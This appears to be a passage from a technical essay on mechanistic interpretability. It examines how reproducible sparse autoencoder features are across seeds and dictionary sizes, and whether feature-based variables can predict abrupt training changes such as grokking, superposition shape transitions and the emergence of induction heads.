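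By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. The standard isn't especially strict, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. But it is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

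Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A feature that makes sense to a person may therefore not appear in most other runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, made a similar comparison across 96 seeds on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all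 differed.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. They took four times as many unstable features because these are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capitals, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings.

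They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, which suggests that stability reflects something the trained model has learned. Automatic explanations of features could still score well on the random model, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of this than stability is.

Stability also depends on the kind of autoencoder. The autoencoders in the main experiment keep the 64 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. An older design instead penalizes the total strength of the active features. With a similar number of active features, 81 per cent of the older design's features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main design. Researchers can get more reproducible features by accepting a less accurate description.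 Reproducible features may still be the wrong ones, because a method with a consistent bias will give the same wrong answer every time.

### Changing the size

The older design has a bias of this kind. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with separate entries for them is penalized for a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry of length 1, pointing midway between the two, reproduces the same activations with a strength of only 1.41. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn combinations of colour and shape, even if the network represents them separately.

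In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found signs that the features sparse autoencoders find in GPT-2 are not canonical, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. To test whether the features could be divided, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It described each direction with about four entries from a list of 2,304. The "Einstein" direction, for example, split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

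A language model given the explanations of these entries picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the entries explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

The entries closely resembled features that smaller dictionaries learn directly from GPT-2. This complicates the idea that a larger dictionary simply shows a finer scale. Each spin in the magnet belongs to one block, but the "Einstein" feature belongs to several broader features at once.

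Small dictionaries also miss features that larger ones find. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one, or 43 per cent, had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they contained new information. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

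### Changing the input

Experiments on seed and size compare directions, so they don't show whether a feature responds the same way to a reworded sentence. A fair test of a feature labelled "requests for dangerous information" would fix a set of paraphrases in advance and check that the feature stays active and has the same effect on the output. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest, but do not show, that stable features would do better on this test than unstable ones, because stable features depend less on spelling and punctuation.

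Feature absorption shows how the relation between a feature and the input can fail when the input changes in a way that should not matter. A dictionary may contain a feature for words that begin with L that is active on "lake" and "letter" but not on "lion", because a separate "lion" feature is active instead. A researcher who relied on the general feature would then get the wrong answer for "lion" because of how the autoencoder divides words among its features, even if the network itself treats "lion" as a word that begins with L.

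Absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves.

### Different features, same subspace

Defenders of features can reply that physicists don't expect a unique set of coarse variables either, since different coarse-graining schemes can lead to the same effective theory. Freeborn likewise allows that different calculations can represent the same effective variable if they play the same part in the governing relation. The test should therefore apply to that relation rather than to the exact list of features.

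Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still describe the same representation equally well. Suppose a network represents the months of the year as points on a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary. Each direction is now 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no features by the usual standard. But both describe the same plane, and any law about positions in that plane can be written in terms of either one.

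Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for its own. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within a shared subspace can therefore produce unstable features, but it may not explain all of them.

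*PhysSAE* (2026) reports that, in networks that solve the equations of physics, matched features from different autoencoder seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. But the measured localization of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves started from different seeds.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats every unmatched feature as an error, but it removes some of what made features attractive. If only the plane is stable, a researcher can't attach a lasting meaning to one direction within it. The subspace is also large in GPT-2, where the unstable features have an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions. Replacing them with their subspace would therefore not produce a small set of variables.

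The comparison with physics also needs a law that holds in both descriptions. For two dictionaries, a researcher would have to state a law in the features of one, translate it into the features of the other, and get the same predictions about the network. If the dictionaries share a subspace, this translation is possible, but the researcher still needs a law to translate.

### Whether different networks grow alike

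A second reply is that if different networks come to represent the world in the same way, their shared structure can't be an accident of one autoencoder. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024, this happens as models grow, even between image models and text models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the evidence for the hypothesis depends on how one measures similarity. With a limited sample, measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs in two networks give higher scores as the number of dimensions grows, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper models because they offer more pairs to choose from.

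To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other, and recalculated the score many times. They took as their threshold τ the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles would exceed, and defined the corrected score as

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 0.5.

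The correction was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. It lowered the correlation between a pair's linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure finds the ten inputs closest to a given one in each network and calculates the share that appears on both lists, which would be about 1 per cent by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. More able language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more alike.

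This is evidence of common structure that does not depend on any dictionary, so it can't settle which of two dictionaries better describes a network. It also supports shared categories more than shared quantities. Two networks may both place passages about Einstein close to passages about Turing, but a law that uses the strength of a "scientist" feature depends on how far each passage lies along that feature's direction, and a list of neighbours does not determine this.

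## Whether feature-level variables have predicted abrupt changes in training

The last of the four requirements for a collective variable was that it help predict what training will do next. A feature may fail this requirement even if two networks share it and two autoencoders both find it. Besides the specialization of a student network, researchers have used features to explain abrupt changes in networks that learn modular addition, in a toy model of superposition, and in the formation of induction heads.

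### Addition on a circle

Power and others reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often fit their training examples perfectly, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then improve sharply. This late jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (100 + 50 gives 37). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs to approach 100 per cent accuracy on the rest.

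The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them through identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.

It then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

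With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main experiment). If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets only about 1.4, because its scores at frequencies 35 and 52 are negative.

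Each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine, so the circuit uses ten directions in the activations of 512 units. Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside these directions, and the loss fell by half. When they instead removed the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing uniformly. Ten variables are therefore enough to predict this network's answers. This is a much better result for closure than any replacement model of a language model has achieved.

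### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the circuit to define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies contribute to the output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

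During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its examples and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit formed, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the next few thousand epochs, as the network discarded what it had memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this drop as the point when the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorized one, whose noise had been causing errors in the network's answers.

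Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, drives the switch from memorization to the circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights. With less weight decay the jump came much later, and with no regularization the networks did not grok. When the networks had enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, without a late jump.

Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and then looked for them earlier in training. Someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. They could not have reused the list from an earlier run either, because the task favours no frequency over another. The measures also have no critical value, and Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the jump will come.

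They did track one feature-based quantity that can be measured without such a list, namely how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. But this concentration increased sharply only as the network discarded its memorized answers, when test loss was already dropping.

Later work extended the measures to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes one measure of how few frequencies dominate and another of whether the weights favour sines or cosines. The first tracks grokking well in modular addition and the second in modular multiplication, so a researcher has to know something about the solution before choosing which measure to use. The circuit also depends on the network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found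 three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but in simpler networks the number was about half the modulus, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is a first-order transition. In such a transition, a quantity jumps from one value to another, as the density of water does when it boils. In the mean-field magnet, by contrast, magnetization shrinks smoothly to zero as the temperature approaches Tc.

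Their order parameter Φ is the overlap between the weights of one hidden unit and the direction that determines the correct answer. They train the network with weight decay and random noise until it reaches equilibrium, where the probability of finding a unit with overlap Φ is proportional to

exp(−d·S(Φ)).

Here d is the number of input components, and S is a function that can be pictured as a landscape of valleys. At first, nearly all units are in the valley at Φ = 0, where units do not reflect the teacher. Another valley, near Φ = 1, is higher and almost empty. If it is higher by 0.1 and d is 150, a unit is about three million times less likely to be at its bottom than at the bottom of the first. Once the two valleys are level, units appear in both. A small change in S therefore has a large effect, which becomes more abrupt as d grows.

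As some units align with the teacher, the network's error shrinks, which weakens the force driving alignment. The result is a mixed phase in which a fraction of the units have learned the feature and the rest have not, much as droplets coexist in equilibrium with vapour. With enough data, every unit specializes.

The first test used a teacher whose answer was a linear function of one direction in the input plus a smaller cubic part. Rubin and colleagues calculated that the transition depends on a single combination of settings,

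u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, N is the number of hidden units, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. For their teacher, the critical value of u was about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 input components, 700 hidden units and σₐ² = 8/700, u reaches this value when σ² drops to 0.18. In an ensemble of 200 trained networks, the cubic part of the answer began to appear at about that noise strength. The transition sharpened and the measured distribution of Φ moved closer to the calculated one as Rubin and colleagues scaled up the networks and their data.

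This successfully predicts a critical value from settings one can choose before training. It also shows why features matter here. An infinitely wide network, which does not form features, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. These networks began to learn it with 3,000, because learning the linear part had already aligned them with the right direction.

The theory does not predict when a training run will grok, because it describes networks at equilibrium. Its control parameters are noise, dataset size and width, not training time. Its main approximation replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that usually defines grokking. Separate experiments with finite datasets did show such a gap. Computing the order parameter also requires knowing the teacher's direction.

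For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically and did not train networks to check them. With 401 numbers and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the test error drops by 30 per cent between those values. The calculated weights have the wave-like form that Andrey Gromov found in earlier experiments. The calculation uses a special form of weight decay to keep the frequencies separate, but Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for a more natural form.

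*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites this theory as the strongest justification for describing sudden changes during training as phase transitions, and proposes its own order parameters for small language models. But the paper describes the two valleys as changing places as training time increases, which Rubin and colleagues did not calculate, and applying their result to language model training is so far an analogy.

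### The order in which frequencies appear

A theory of timing has to follow the weights through training. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, do this for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They divide the hidden units into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Each dormant unit turns towards whatever the active units have not yet explained, and its growth depends on its utility,

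U = average of (the unit's output × the remaining error).

The first dormant unit to reach a set size becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the dormant units begin to compete over the remaining error.

The growth law explains why each step looks sudden. In the network that Kunin and colleagues used for modular addition, a well-aligned unit of size s grows at a rate proportional to s², so growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes ten times as long as growing from 0.1 to 1. The unit follows the same law throughout, but for most of that time it is too small to notice.

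Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern and trained the network to produce the copy for the sum. Any such pattern is a combination of waves. They proved that utility is highest when a unit's weights form a wave at the strongest frequency in the pattern, and that utility has no other local peaks, so nearly every starting point leads to such a wave. Once the network has learned that frequency, the same argument applies to the next strongest. The minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so with units of the same starting size, a wave half as strong can take eight times as long.

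In the experiment, the pattern for 20 numbers contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss will start at 6.56, level off at 1.56 and again at 0.31, and then reach zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical version of the theory, started from the same weights, closely matched its progress. Because the strengths are known before training, a researcher can forecast the order in which the network learns these features. The formula for timing gives only a lower limit, and the full theory has to be simulated.

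The forecast does not carry over to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They gave each number its own input, which in this scheme is a pattern with a single spike. A spike contains every frequency at equal strength, so all the frequencies tie in the ranking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" account to explain how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights, and applies it to the whole course of grokking, from memorization to generalization. Kunin and colleagues also trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen examples on which their network could show a late jump.

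### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy model of superposition is a small network that has to pass many features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Three features that share two dimensions as a triangle get two thirds of a dimension each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the share per feature clusters at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 1/2 for a pair of opposite directions and 2/5 for a pentagon, or at zero for features that the network ignores. Several of these shapes also solve the old physics problem of how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The share works as an order parameter because we can tell from its value which arrangement a feature belongs to.

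Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated when a network should switch from one arrangement of features to another. Their network passes six features through two dimensions, and only one feature is present in each example. It can represent all six as the corners of a hexagon, or represent five as the corners of a pentagon and ignore the sixth. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.0482 against 0.0687) but is more complex, in the sense used by singular learning theory.

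For these two shapes, the complexity λ is half the number of adjustable quantities that the shape fixes. The network has 18 in total. The hexagon fixes all of them except its overall rotation, so its λ is 17/2, or 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the ignored feature's two weights and threshold free within limits, so its λ is 14/2, or 7.

After n training examples, a Bayesian calculation assigns the most probability to the arrangement with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

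F = nL + λ·ln n + c,

where c is a constant for each arrangement. The first term rewards a good fit and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. With 100 examples, the hexagon's better fit is worth about 2.1 and its extra complexity costs 6.9, so these two terms favour the pentagon. With 2,000 examples, the better fit is worth 41 and the complexity costs 11.4, so they favour the hexagon.

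The exact crossover also depends on the constants. Chen and colleagues calculated that it should occur at about 600 examples, then sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution for ten datasets of each size. The most common arrangement changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The predicted transition was close to the observed one, as it was for Rubin and colleagues' noise strength.

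Chen and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, where the free energy favours the hexagon. The networks moved from several kinds of square towards the pentagon, and the loss plateaued at values that matched the arrangements the researchers had classified. Each drop in loss came with a rise in estimated complexity, which is consistent with the theory. But the researchers never observed the step from pentagon to hexagon. They point out that the two arrangements might be far apart or separated by a barrier, or that the step might be possible but rare.

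A forecast based on the free energy that these networks would end up as hexagons would have been wrong. Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. If they are right, the free energy can be used to list the changes that might occur during training, but not to predict which will occur or when.

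In *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) defends starting with equilibrium. He argues that networks usually have many more weights than their data require, so there is no reason to expect them to get stuck for extremely long times, and that researchers have found ordinary training to be roughly Bayesian. But the equilibrium forecast disagreed with ordinary training in the one case here where researchers compared them directly, though that network had only 18 parameters and may be an unfair test of his argument.

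### Induction heads

Induction heads are an example closer to practical language models. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier B and predicts C. It depends on an earlier head, which copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. The induction head finds the position that records B and copies the token at that position.

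According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads emerge abruptly, at the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models harms this ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) has strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these small models, but for large models with MLPs it relies mainly on correlations, which could have another cause.

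Gautam Reddy built a reduced model of this change in 2023. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as a three-parameter model that sets the attention scores directly instead of deriving them from large weight matrices. Reddy traced the sudden onset to a chain of steps, each of little use until the others work. In a simplified version, suppose the benefit is the product of three strengths: how well the first head copies, how well the second head finds the match, and how much the output relies on the result. If all three are 0.1, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the benefit. If the other two are 0.9, the same rise adds 0.081. Learning is therefore slow while all three are weak and speeds up as they grow, because each improvement makes the others more valuable.

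Saxe and colleagues' linear modes grow suddenly for a similar reason, since the strength of a mode is also a product of weights. Kunin and colleagues derived similar stepwise learning in a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its context. Its attention heads activate one after another, and each learns the strongest pattern in the inputs that no earlier head has captured. Kunin and colleagues started from the equations of training, whereas Reddy started with a known mechanism and chose parameters to describe it. However, the heads in Kunin and colleagues' model do not perform induction.

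Reduced models can also suggest what should speed up or delay the change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer. In earlier experiments, in-context learning also depended on the data distribution, such as whether items appeared in bursts or evenly over time. Context length and burstiness therefore act as control parameters. The prediction that longer contexts delay induction heads can be tested in a larger model, but it gives only the direction of the effect, not the training step at which the heads will appear.

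It is also unclear whether three parameters would be enough for a larger model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers and MLPs, although the principle of matching repeated sequences remains. Reddy's parameters describe one pair of heads that performs one function. If several groups of heads share that function, or if MLPs perform part of it, a researcher might have to find the groups in the trained model before writing down the reduced model.

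### From small tasks to language models

These small systems show that at least some abrupt changes in training can be predicted. Rubin and colleagues calculated a critical noise strength, Chen and colleagues a critical number of examples, and Kunin and colleagues an order of learning, and simulations agreed with all three. Each calculation used a few variables rather than the individual weights.

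But in most of these cases, the researchers knew what the network was supposed to find. Rubin and colleagues chose the teacher's direction, Chen and colleagues could enumerate the possible arrangements of six features, and Kunin and colleagues chose the pattern whose waves the network learned. Reddy began with a circuit that others had already identified. The exception is Nanda and colleagues, who did not design their network's solution and identified the variables only after the change. A language model has no teacher, and the features a sparse autoencoder finds at the end of training may not be the ones to watch at the beginning.

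Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Larger models use more circuits, which may form at different times, so overall performance could improve gradually even if each circuit formed suddenly. A single circuit could also form without noticeably changing the average loss. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that language models' average loss falls smoothly with size even though their scores on many benchmarks jump. They also cite work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned many human chess concepts quickly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of training. This is evidence that recognizable concepts can change rapidly in a much larger system, but the work did not predict the change in advance.

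Ringel raises a more general doubt, which he calls the explainability paradox. If researchers found equations that they could solve quickly and that gave the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, they could build a good classifier with very little computation by solving the equations instead of training the network. Ringel considers this highly unlikely. He mainly hopes for universality, which would let a toy model capture something true of larger networks. He also hopes that some aspects of a network can be treated separately from the rest.

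The paradox is a strong argument against a simple theory of everything a language model outputs, but a weaker one against a forecast of a single transition. Someone who knew that a model would learn to continue repeated sequences at around step 10,000 would still have to train it. The calculations for small networks are already limited in this way, since the critical noise strength predicts when units will align with a teacher but doesn't give every weight in the network.

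None of these studies used features to forecast a transition in a large language model. The early signal from susceptibilities came from completed runs of a small model, and the early signal from the gradient norm in fine-tuning does not identify the behaviour that will change. Rubin and colleagues suggest, as a possible warning sign for grokking, that a few units begin to stand out from the rest along the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. Checking for this would not require knowing the teacher, but they left testing it as a forecast to future work.
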